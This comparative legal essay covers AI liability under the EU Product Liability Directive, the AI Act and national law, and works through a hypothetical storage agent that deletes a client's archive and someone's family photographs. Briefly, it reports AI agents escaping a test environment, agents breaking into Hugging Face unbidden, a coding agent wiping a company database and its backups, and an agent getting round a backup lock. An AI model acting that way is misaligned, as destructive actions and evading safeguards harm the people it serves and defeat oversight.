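Common law judges once created crimes, and the definition of murder in England still comes from them. But American federal courts have had no power to create crimes since 1812, and the House of Lords gave up that power in the early 1970s. For new offences, judges in all four countries therefore have the same job of deciding what the legislature's words cover. The difference between codes and precedents matters less in criminal law, where judges have largely stopped making rules, than in areas where they may still make them.

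The reason is that judges apply a new rule to the case in which they make it. That is tolerable in private law. The owner of the tugboat whose boiler killed Teffaine, for example, had to pay under a principle that the Cour de cassation announced after the explosion. Someone imprisoned under a rule that nobody could have read beforehand has a much stronger complaint. Legislatures in any of the four countries could make it a crime to let a dangerous AI agent escape through gross carelessness, but none of them could apply that offence to what happened in July 2026.

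## What do new laws on AI liability cover?

The European Union's new law on defective products is the broadest statute so far on harm caused by AI, because a developer whose system is defective must compensate the people it injures even if the developer was careful. The law covers only products first marketed after 8 December 2026, so most claims over AI agents already in use will fall under older rules. New developments in common law countries are limited to a California statute that removes one defence, a trial judge's ruling on one chatbot app, and non-binding guidance.

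### Software becomes a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers call the Product Liability Directive, contains the new rules and replaces the 1985 directive. Each member state must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under article 3, national versions may not be stricter or milder than the directive except where it allows a choice.

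The EU's new Product Liability Directive, as first published, applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The old directive continued to cover products marketed before that date, so neither covered a product marketed on the day itself. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, mentions the correction that moved the date back by a day.

Article 4 settles the old dispute over whether software is a product by listing it as one, alongside electricity and raw materials. Software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay, as long as a business supplies it. The exception is open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German bill to implement the directive, states that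 developers of AI systems are therefore liable too.

The directive's preamble excludes information as such from product liability, which may cause trouble. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical paper. American judges had reached the same result in a 1991 case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms.

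A chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom is harder to classify. Its developer can argue that the answer is information, like the horseradish column. The injured user can reply that no columnist wrote the answer, that the software's whole function is to generate answers, and that software that generates lethal ones is unsafe. The user's argument seems better, but the Court of Justice has not had to decide the question.

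### The same question in a Florida courtroom

A federal trial judge in Florida faced a version of this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III took his own life after months of conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google, arguing in part that the app was a defective product. The defendants argued that it was a service and that she was really objecting to the words in the conversations.

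On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. This included Garcia's complaints about design choices, such as the lack of a proper age check or a way to exclude indecent content. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

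That is close to the European distinction between software and information, and the Florida court reached it seven months after Garcia sued, whereas the directive took more than four years from proposal to application. But Judge Conway was only deciding whether the case could continue, no other court has to follow her, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeal court could review the point. A developer who faces a similar claim in another state can therefore argue the whole question again, which it cannot do in the EU, at least about the software.

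### Who has to pay

Under article 8, the main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an AI system means the developer. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's system or builds a system for its own use. If the developer of a component causes the defect, the injured person can sue that developer as well. Suppose a Dutch firm sells a shopping agent under its own brand, built on an American company's language model. A person injured by a defect in the model can sue either company for the full compensation.

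If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer liable, along with any representative in the EU that has a written mandate from the manufacturer. If there is neither, the claimant can seek compensation from a company that stores and ships the product, though this is little help with software. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

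Deployers are not on this list, so a hotel that buys a booking agent and uses it carelessly is not liable under the directive. It may become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes the agent outside the developer's control. A change is usually substantial if it gives the agent a new purpose or character that the developer had not foreseen and makes it more dangerous. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian consultant who builds his own software, concludes in his guide *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, but someone who rewrites an open-source program and sells it probably does.

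National law still decides what a deployer owes, because article 2 preserves claims based on something other than a defect. In France, these include claims based on fault and probably custody. But the Cour de cassation held in 2018 that a claim against a manufacturer as custodian of a product it has already put into circulation amounts to a claim about a defect, so the product rules apply. This leaves little room to argue that an AI developer keeps custody of a system's structure while the deployer has custody of its behaviour.

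Under article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Only fault by the victim, or by someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce it. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages. A European court that found the car defective would order the manufacturer to pay the injured bystander the full amount, and the manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

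### Which victims and which losses

Only human beings can claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. The new directive drops the old one's €500 threshold for property damage claims.

The directive does not cover property that its owner uses exclusively for work, or data used even partly for work. If an AI agent ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for work and at home, along with the picture archive on it, the laptop is covered but the pictures may not be. The photographer might then recover only the price of the laptop.

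The larger gap is pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article for businesses, explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. Article 15 stops companies from excluding liability for injuries in their terms and conditions. To recover money that an agent wastes, a customer has to rely on contract law and any national rules that restrict unfair terms.

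Most disputes over AI agents so far would therefore fall outside the directive. Jonas could not use it to recover the €5,000 his shopping agent spent on a coffee grinder. The Munich publishers whom Google's AI linked to a scam could not claim because they are companies, and neither could Hugging Face. A bereaved airline passenger whom a chatbot misinforms about a refund has lost only money. The directive most helps people injured by machines that software controls, and users with a recognised psychological illness that a chatbot caused. Their cases are the gravest, but agents that mostly buy, write and log in will more often cause harm that the directive does not cover.

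Compensation for pain and suffering depends on each EU member state's law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, reports that Germany's bill applied the country's general rules on such damages. The Dutch bill did not repeat the condition that psychological harm must be medically recognised. Compensation for the same injury may therefore differ considerably between the two countries.

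### When does a system that keeps changing have a defect?

A product is defective under article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, instructions and presentation, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so a developer cannot avoid liability by proving that the agent learned it after release.

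The old directive in effect judged a product as it was when the manufacturer put it into circulation, which suited products that don't change after sale. The new one judges a product as it is when it leaves the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Most AI agents run on their developer's servers or depend on them, so the developer may never lose control. While it has control, the developer is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates that safety requires. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the previous one was defective.

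These rules do not specify how safe an AI agent has to be. Suppose an agent that manages household files deletes a family's photographs once in 100,000 tasks, and a careful person would do so about as often. The developer will argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, and that its warnings told users to keep copies. The family will answer that a program should not delete anything without asking. Both arguments are consistent with the wording of article 7. Judges who already apply the same test to cars and medical implants will have to decide, and for some years courts in different countries may reach different conclusions.

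Developers can also avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. The Court of Justice held in 1997, under the old directive, that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. If the developer still controls the system after launch, the relevant time includes the whole period of control, so knowledge acquired after launch seems to count. Since July 2026, for example, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could know agents sometimes break out of a test environment. The defense is easier to argue for a defect in one particular model, because researchers often cannot find such faults until the model misbehaves.

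Although the directive is supposed to harmonise the law, states may refuse this defence. Freeman and colleagues list Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and six others as keeping it, while Finland will continue to do without it. If an AI agent injures one user in Hamburg and another in Helsinki through the same undiscoverable defect, the developer may owe full compensation to the user in Helsinki and nothing to the one in Hamburg.

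### Proving it

The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Suppose an AI agent that runs a family's heating sets the hot water far too high, and a child is scalded.

The parents must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the hospital record and the temperature shown on the boiler. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, for example the agent's logs and the results of safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

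If the developer complies, the parents can obtain the same presumption by proving an obvious malfunction during normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once they establish the defect, the court presumes that it caused the scald, because overheated water typically causes scalds.

The logs may show only that the agent raised the temperature, with no usable explanation. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the parents face excessive difficulties in proving the point and show that it is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by proving that a broken sensor reported cold water.

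This is a bigger change in civil law countries than it would be in England or America, where parties already have to disclose documents. A German court normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so a standard of "likely" lowers the threshold considerably. Reed Smith reports that the Belgian government acknowledges the disclosure duty goes beyond Belgium's existing procedure. Both sides will still have to pay consultants and engineers, and a defendant can also obtain an order for evidence the claimant holds.

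### Twenty-seven national versions

Germany's bill, Bundestag paper 21/4297, became law in time to apply from 9 December 2026, replacing the German statute of 1989. The government sent it to parliament on 25 February, and the Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The bill passed on 8 October, the date scheduled for the final vote in Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a notice on the Bundestag's website. The act was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on a German technology site, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software fault leads to damages.

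At least three other states have adopted their laws. For the rest, the table draws on Reed Smith's survey, made less than four months before the deadline, and Januschewsky's account of Austria.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted by early December | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany |
| Draft law ready by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
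| Early preparation in late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to finish in the autumn. Austria published a draft in October, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. France had set up a working group of ministries.

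A missed deadline matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Without a new French statute, a French claimant must rely on the existing articles of the Civil Code, which judges have to interpret as closely to the directive as the wording permits. Judges could fairly easily read "movable" to include software, since a French minister told parliament in 1998 that it did. They would have more difficulty finding the directive's new presumptions in the existing articles. If interpretation fails, the claimant can seek damages from the French state for its delay in a second lawsuit.

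Legal family did not determine which countries carried out the 1985 directive on time either. Britain carried it out in 1987, Germany in 1989, and France in 1998, ten years late. With the new directive, Ireland, the largest common law country left in the EU, was in the same early group as France.

### What the AI Act gives a victim

The AI Act, the EU regulation of 2024 on the safety of AI systems, gives an injured person no right to compensation. The authorities began enforcing a large part of it on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported, and they can impose heavy fines, but none of that money goes to victims. Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator, and article 86 lets them ask a deployer to explain a decision that seriously affects them, such as a refused loan, if the deployer based it on a system the Act classes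 as high-risk.

The Act can still help someone win damages under other laws. If a developer breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements, courts presume under article 10 of the Product Liability Directive that the product was defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm. A German claimant might also rely on the rule in section 823 about breaches of protective statutes, which can cover lost money, but German lawyers disagree about which of the Act's duties qualify.

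A 2026 amendment, part of a package known as the AI omnibus, has postponed much of this help. The requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. They will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The new product rules will therefore operate for a year or more before claimants can rely on a breach of these requirements, which is one of the easier ways to prove a defect in AI.

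### The law that the Commission dropped

The Commission had planned a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to claims under national fault rules, including claims against deployers and claims by companies. *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA* (Wery, 2022) describes this proposal and the one on product liability, both of which the Commission made on 28 September 2022.

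The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would mainly have changed the rules of proof, without creating a new duty to pay compensation. If a claimant showed that a deployer had carelessly breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

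The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, date the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025. They point out that EU law still has no general liability regime for AI.

The incidents in the summer of 2026 revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview published that October, the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal had left. A few days later, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability in a parliamentary debate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big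 mistake" and wanted the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for an act that would also cover AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

The cases still open are those of a business whose files an agent destroys, a person whom a biased system rejects, or anyone harmed by a deployer's carelessness. The best-known argument on each side doesn't quite address them. Van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like a charger, so the comparison supports a law that Europe has. Kokalari's answer is even weaker here, because the AI Act compensates nobody and her own package postponed a core part of it.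 The withdrawn proposal would have helped these claimants only if national law already recognised their kind of loss, so a German café that lost a weekend's trade would still have faced the limits of section 823.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, because a developer can avoid liability under the product rules by proving that it neither marketed a system nor put it into service, which may be true of a model in a laboratory test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. No proposal is before Parliament yet, and Parliament can ask the Commission for one but cannot introduce it itself.

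### California removes an excuse

California has legislated more quickly and on a much smaller scale. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its introduction, added one short section to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

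The section is broader than the European directive because it applies to deployers and users as well as developers, to claims by companies, and to lost money as well as injuries. But it does not create a new claim. A person whose files an agent deletes must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground, and the defendant can still use its other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

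Those exceptions are difficult to apply. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI may still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, and its evidence would be largely that the agents did something nobody had told them to do. Judges will have to admit that evidence on the question of foreseeability but reject it as a defense that the agents acted autonomously.

It is also uncertain how many defendants the section will affect. Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot failed in Canada without any such statute, and American courts do not treat software as a person who can be held liable. In practice, the section may save claimants the expense of defeating this defense. It also prevents juries from accepting the argument.

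### Guidance without force

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The project will produce Principles, which recommend what the rules should be. The Institute addresses Principles to courts when an area is so new that there is little established law. Its 1965 text on defective products was instead a Restatement, which sets out the rules that courts have developed.

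The American Law Institute's choice to write principles rather than a restatement is realistic. When it wrote its rule on defective products, it could draw on the California Supreme Court's *Greenman* ruling and decades of cases on dangerous food and machines. For AI agents, it has only a few trial court rulings and the Ninth Circuit's decision on the Perplexity browser. Principles may give judges in fifty states a common starting point and make the law more consistent, but each state's courts can ignore them.

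In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that works on how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on non-deliberate harm from AI. The taskforce concluded that English private law can deal with such harm without a new statute.

The argument starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so a claim has to concern what a person or company did in building, supplying or using it. Negligence law already asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and that test adjusts to the technology. A surgeon owes a patient the same duty with or without an AI tool. Using the tool badly can breach that duty, and one day failing to use it might too. A company that carelessly lets a chatbot give customers false information can be liable under the existing rules on misstatements. Contracts can allocate most of the remaining risk between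 businesses.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person, so the same starting point means that an English company is not vicariously liable for its AI agent as it would be for a clerk. A customer whose records the agent deletes has to prove that the company itself was careless. The Taskforce's reasoning is orthodox, but the resulting difference between clerks and agents is hard to justify to the customer, and a statute could remove it.

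Few cases yet support the statement. No English appeal court has decided who is liable when an autonomous AI system injures someone, so the drafters had to reason from cases on other subjects. The statement also doesn't bind judges, but a High Court judge has adopted the Taskforce's analysis before. In November 2019 the Taskforce published a statement that cryptocurrency can be property in English law, and the judge followed it the next month in a case about a bitcoin ransom. Six years later Parliament confirmed by statute that digital assets can be property.

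That success is only a partial guide. One judge could decide whether bitcoin can be property, but reasonable care in running an AI agent depends on the facts, so a useful standard will take many judgments to develop. Most defendants with a weak case will settle before there is one. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for "goods or electricity", so it is doubtful whether the Act covers an AI agent supplied as software alone. Since Brexit, the EU's new definition does not apply in Great Britain.

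Negligence law could have dealt with harm caused by self-driving cars, as the Taskforce says it can for AI in general, but in 2018 Parliament chose instead to make the insurer pay without proof of fault.

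## How would one AI accident be decided in four countries?

No special rule makes an insurer pay when an AI agent causes harm in an office, so victims have to rely on the general law of contract and liability. Suppose a firm that stores records for other businesses is running out of space, and an employee tells its AI agent to free some. The agent mistakes some old folders for rubbish and deletes them along with their backups. One folder was the archive of a client, an engineering company, which spends €200,000 rebuilding its records from paper plans and emails. Another, named "Family photographs", held the only copies of pictures belonging to Nadia, a private individual. Her brother works for the client and had put them there with the client's permission.

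The client has a contract with the firm, but Nadia does not. Neither has one with the agent's developer, and nobody is hurt.

The story is realistic. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that a single command to the cloud provider also wiped the backups and the outage lasted 30 hours. Both articles rely on the founder's account, and some later reports say that PocketOS got the data back.

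The outcome depends largely on how careful the firm was. It might have carelessly let the agent delete backups without anyone's approval, or it might have chosen a reputable agent, tested it and locked the backups, but the agent got round the lock.

### If a clerk had done it

If a clerk had carelessly deleted the folders, the client could have recovered damages even from a careful firm in all four countries, because a business that promises careful work generally answers for the staff who do it. Whether Nadia could recover would have depended on the country. English, Californian and French employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, however carefully they manage their staff. A German employer can avoid liability to someone outside the contract, such as Nadia, by proving that it chose and supervised the clerk properly.

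An employer can be liable for a wrong its employee commits, but a software agent cannot commit a legal wrong for which the firm would then be liable. The law could close this gap by treating the agent like an employee. One reason to do so is that the firm benefits from the agent's work. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) give a similar reason for strict liability in general, that the defendant created the risk and profits from it. But they also observe that autonomous AI shifts control from users to producers. An employer can retrain a clerk who deletes the wrong folder, whereas the firm can only change the agent's settings or stop using it.

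### England

The client sues the firm for breach of contract. Unless the contract promises more, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires the firm to work with reasonable care and skill. The client must prove that the firm did not, which is easy against the careless firm. If the firm kept no logs, the court may draw inferences in the client's favour, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's analysis as summarised in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The client recovers its €200,000 because having to rebuild records is an ordinary consequence of losing them.

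The client wins against the careful firm if the contract promised a result, such as backups that would always be available. Otherwise the client has to argue that the agent's bad work counts as the firm's. English courts generally accept this argument when a subcontractor was careless, but they have not decided whether it applies to software.

The Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for an AI system, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes two other ways a firm could be liable. A firm is liable if its employee used the agent carelessly. It may also be liable if it owed the victim a "non-delegable" duty, which a defendant cannot meet just by carefully choosing someone or something else to do the work. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, so it could have to pay for a faulty AI diagnosis even if it took every reasonable step. A storage firm is unlikely to owe one to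 a stranger like Nadia.

The firm also can't easily argue that the agent's independent decision was the real cause. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It is easy to foresee that an agent told to free storage might delete too much, but a victim must still show that the firm broke a legal duty.

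Nadia lacks one, at least in negligence, because English courts do not treat ordinary computer files as property that someone can damage. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to return it until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that the company had no right to keep the database, because nobody can possess something intangible. Deleting a file alters a physical disk, but the disks belong to the firm, and claimants usually cannot sue over damage to somebody else's property.

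Parliament confirmed in 2025 that digital things can be property, but did not list which ones. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, thought that ordinary files generally should not qualify, because copying a file leaves its original holder with just as much as before. That reasoning applies better to copying than to deletion. If Nadia had left a shoebox of prints at the firm, the firm would have had to prove that it looked after them properly.

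She has a better claim under data protection law. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce left this law out of its statement. Photographs of recognisable living people are personal data. UK law keeps most of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a company must protect such data from accidental destruction and may have to compensate people for distress. The company avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Nadia might therefore get a modest sum from the careless firm and nothing from the careful one.

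### California

The client's contract claim works much as it does in England, except that the client can demand the firm's logs and internal messages before trial. The firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the client must still prove that the firm worked carelessly or broke a promise.

Nadia's chances depend on whether the court treats her files as property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v Employers Fire* (2003), a Californian appeal court held that a business that lost its database in a computer crash had not suffered a "direct physical loss". The judges were interpreting an insurance policy, so a court hearing a negligence claim could decide differently. Nadia could cite section 655 of California's Civil Code, under which a person can own products of labour or skill, such as an author's composition. Section 3355 would then help her claim the photographs'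 "peculiar value" to her, if the firm had notice of it. The folder's name arguably gave that notice.

If the files are not property, her loss is purely economic or emotional. California courts allow negligence claims for pure economic loss only where the parties had a special relationship, and she had no relationship with the firm.

Even if she overcomes that obstacle, the careful firm owes her nothing unless it is liable for the agent's acts as it would be for a clerk's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) weighs against her. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes a comment in it under which software can be neither a principal nor an agent. The comment classes programs, like animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

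The comment describes programs as they are "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell argues that the drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions, and that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. Nadia only needs a rule that makes the firm pay when the agent does something that would be careless if a clerk did it. A court or legislature could adopt that rule directly, without making the agent a person who can hold property or appear in court.

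In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to applying the rules on human agents to software, but find those rules useful as a list of harms to avoid. A human agent has authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. An assistant told to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning may reasonably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, because the employer set the goal and left the method open. An instruction to free some storage also leaves the method open, but no sensible clerk would take it as permission to delete the only copy of a client's archive.

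A clerk who does so may be fired or sued, but these threats do not deter software. Desai and Riedl therefore prefer technical limits in the interfaces through which programs act. Such a limit could have prevented the worst of the PocketOS loss, since a single command erased both the database and its backups. Their advice is sound for future firms, but it does not settle who pays when a limit fails.

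### Mobley v. Workday

One California case appears to contradict the Restatement. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

The federal statutes on discrimination by race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting applicants. She saw no distinction in the statutes between delegating that function to software and to a human.

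By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because it took no part in the choice. The judge also considered a vendor that secretly designed a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and it seemed that nobody would be unless the vendor could be held liable as their agent.

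The judge treated Workday, the company, as the agent, not its software, so the ruling does not contradict the Restatement. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) concludes that "the algorithm was always the agent", but in its legal argument the agent is the vendor. A Californian regulation of October 2025, which Chang cites in support, also defines an agent as "any person" acting for an employer, including through an automated decision system.

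The case is still far from a final judgment. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 the court allowed disability claims on the theory that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of illness, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Another firm, Duane Morris, stresses that the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, not on the merits.

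*Mobley* is of limited help to Nadia. The storage agent resembles Workday's software more than a spreadsheet, because it selected which folders were expendable. But the discrimination statutes make an employer's agent liable in its own right, and negligence law has no equivalent rule. Nadia would have to show that the developer itself was careless. To hold the firm liable for that carelessness, she would also have to show that the developer was more than an independent contractor, because customers are not normally liable for a contractor's carelessness. The careful firm would probably owe her nothing.

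### France

A French court would first ask what the firm promised its client. If it promised only to do its best, the client must prove carelessness. If it promised a result, it is liable for failing to deliver it unless it proves force majeure. A fault in the firm's own system would be unlikely to qualify. The damages cover foreseeable loss, which includes the €200,000.

Nadia can use the client's contract too. In 2006 the Cour de cassation let a company sue a landlord for breach of a lease to which the company was not a party. The landlord had neglected premises that someone else rented and the company used for its business. The court confirmed in 2020 that anyone harmed by a breach of contract can rely on the breach in this way. So if the firm promised the client a result and broke that promise, Nadia has a claim even if the firm was careful. Under a 2024 ruling, any limits on liability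 in the contract also apply to the outsider.

French law allows compensation for the kind of loss she suffered. Its general clause on fault covers any damage, and courts have long awarded money for grief over things as well as people. In 1962 the Cour de cassation upheld compensation for the distress of losing a racehorse called Lunus.

If the firm promised only its best efforts, Nadia can try the rule that makes the custodian of a thing strictly liable for the harm it causes. It is uncertain whether software counts as a "thing". The code does not require a thing to be tangible, and French judges have applied the rule to smoke, though smoke, unlike software, is matter. In 2017 the justice ministry drafted a reform that would have limited the rule to tangible things, which suggests that its drafters thought the existing text might cover intangible ones. Parliament never passed the reform.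 Nadia could instead argue that the firm's server caused the harm, but the firm would reply that the server worked perfectly.

She would also have to show that the firm had use, direction and control of the agent. The firm set the task and could switch the agent off, so a judge could well find that it did. The firm's best reply is that nobody controls software that gets around a lock, but accepting that argument would reward firms for using less predictable agents.

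The helper analogy is less useful in France. Article 1242 makes employers liable for their employees, and in 1991 the Cour de cassation showed that judges could add to its categories. A man with a mental disability had set fire to a forest while in the care of a centre, and the court held the association running the centre liable, although the article did not mention such bodies. But the clause it relied on covers harm by "persons" for whom one must answer, and a judge who wanted to apply the article to software would find it easier to classify software as one of the "things" it covers.

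### Germany

Under section 280 of the German Civil Code, a party that breaks its contract must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault, which the careless firm cannot do. The client can claim the cost of reconstructing its data, as the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in 2008 in a case about a boy who destroyed a business's data while trying to install a computer game.

The careful firm can prove that it took care, so the client has to rely on section 278. Under that section, a party is responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract as if the fault were its own, even if it chose them carefully. German scholars disagree about extending this rule to AI by analogy. Supporters, including Teubner, argue that a business should remain responsible to its customers when it replaces staff with software. Critics reply that section 278 requires fault, and that a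 machine cannot be at fault.

The critics' reply is weaker than it sounds because German law defines carelessness objectively, as a failure to take the care that a situation requires. A court can therefore compare what the agent did with what a careful clerk would have done. Setting the standard is harder when agents do things that no clerk could, such as sorting a million files in a minute.

Section 831, which covers harm to strangers, fits AI more easily but would help Nadia less. The helper must have injured someone unlawfully but need not have been at fault, so the machine's lack of a mind is no obstacle. The section presumes the firm's fault, so German courts' reluctance to extend strict liability by analogy matters less. But the careful firm could prove its care, as it could with a clerk, and would then owe Nadia nothing.

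Section 831 would help Nadia only if deleting her photographs injured a protected right. In 1995 the higher regional court in Karlsruhe treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk, but Nadia does not own the firm's disks. Some scholars would recognise a right to one's own data under section 823, but the Federal Court of Justice has not decided whether this right exists. Even if it does, German courts award money for non-material harm only where a statute provides for it, and they normally award nothing for sentimental value.

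The GDPR is such a statute, and it applies in both Germany and France. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid paying merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. The same reasoning should apply when a company blames its software, so Nadia would probably recover a small sum from the careless firm.

### The developer, and the victim whom the new EU rules help

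The client cannot use the EU's new product liability rules because it is a company, and the rules exclude its business records anyway. Nadia can use them if the agent was first marketed after 8 December 2026, because her photographs are private data. She would have to prove a defect, with help from the new presumptions.

The rules cover the cost of restoring data, but nobody can restore these photographs. National law decides whether Nadia gets anything for their sentimental value. A French court would probably award her something and a German court probably would not, so she could have the same right in both countries but receive money only in France.

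The client can claim against the developer only in France, where the 2006 ruling lets it rely on the developer's breach of contract with the firm. The Taskforce thinks that in England the developer of a specialised application may owe a duty of care if it should have known of errors that users would struggle to notice, but that the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not. Such a duty would help neither victim, because the client's loss is purely economic and Nadia's files are probably not property.

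In California, strict product liability does not cover pure economic loss, so Nadia's claim again depends on whether her files are property. If they are, she might argue, as Herbosch (2025) does in *Liability for AI Agents*, that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. American courts hold manufacturers liable for such defects no matter how careful they were.

### The results

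A result marked "settled" rests on statutes or established rulings. One marked "guess" depends on a point that no top court has decided.

| Claim | England | California | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client against the careless firm | Wins (settled) | Wins (settled) | Wins (settled) | Wins (settled) |
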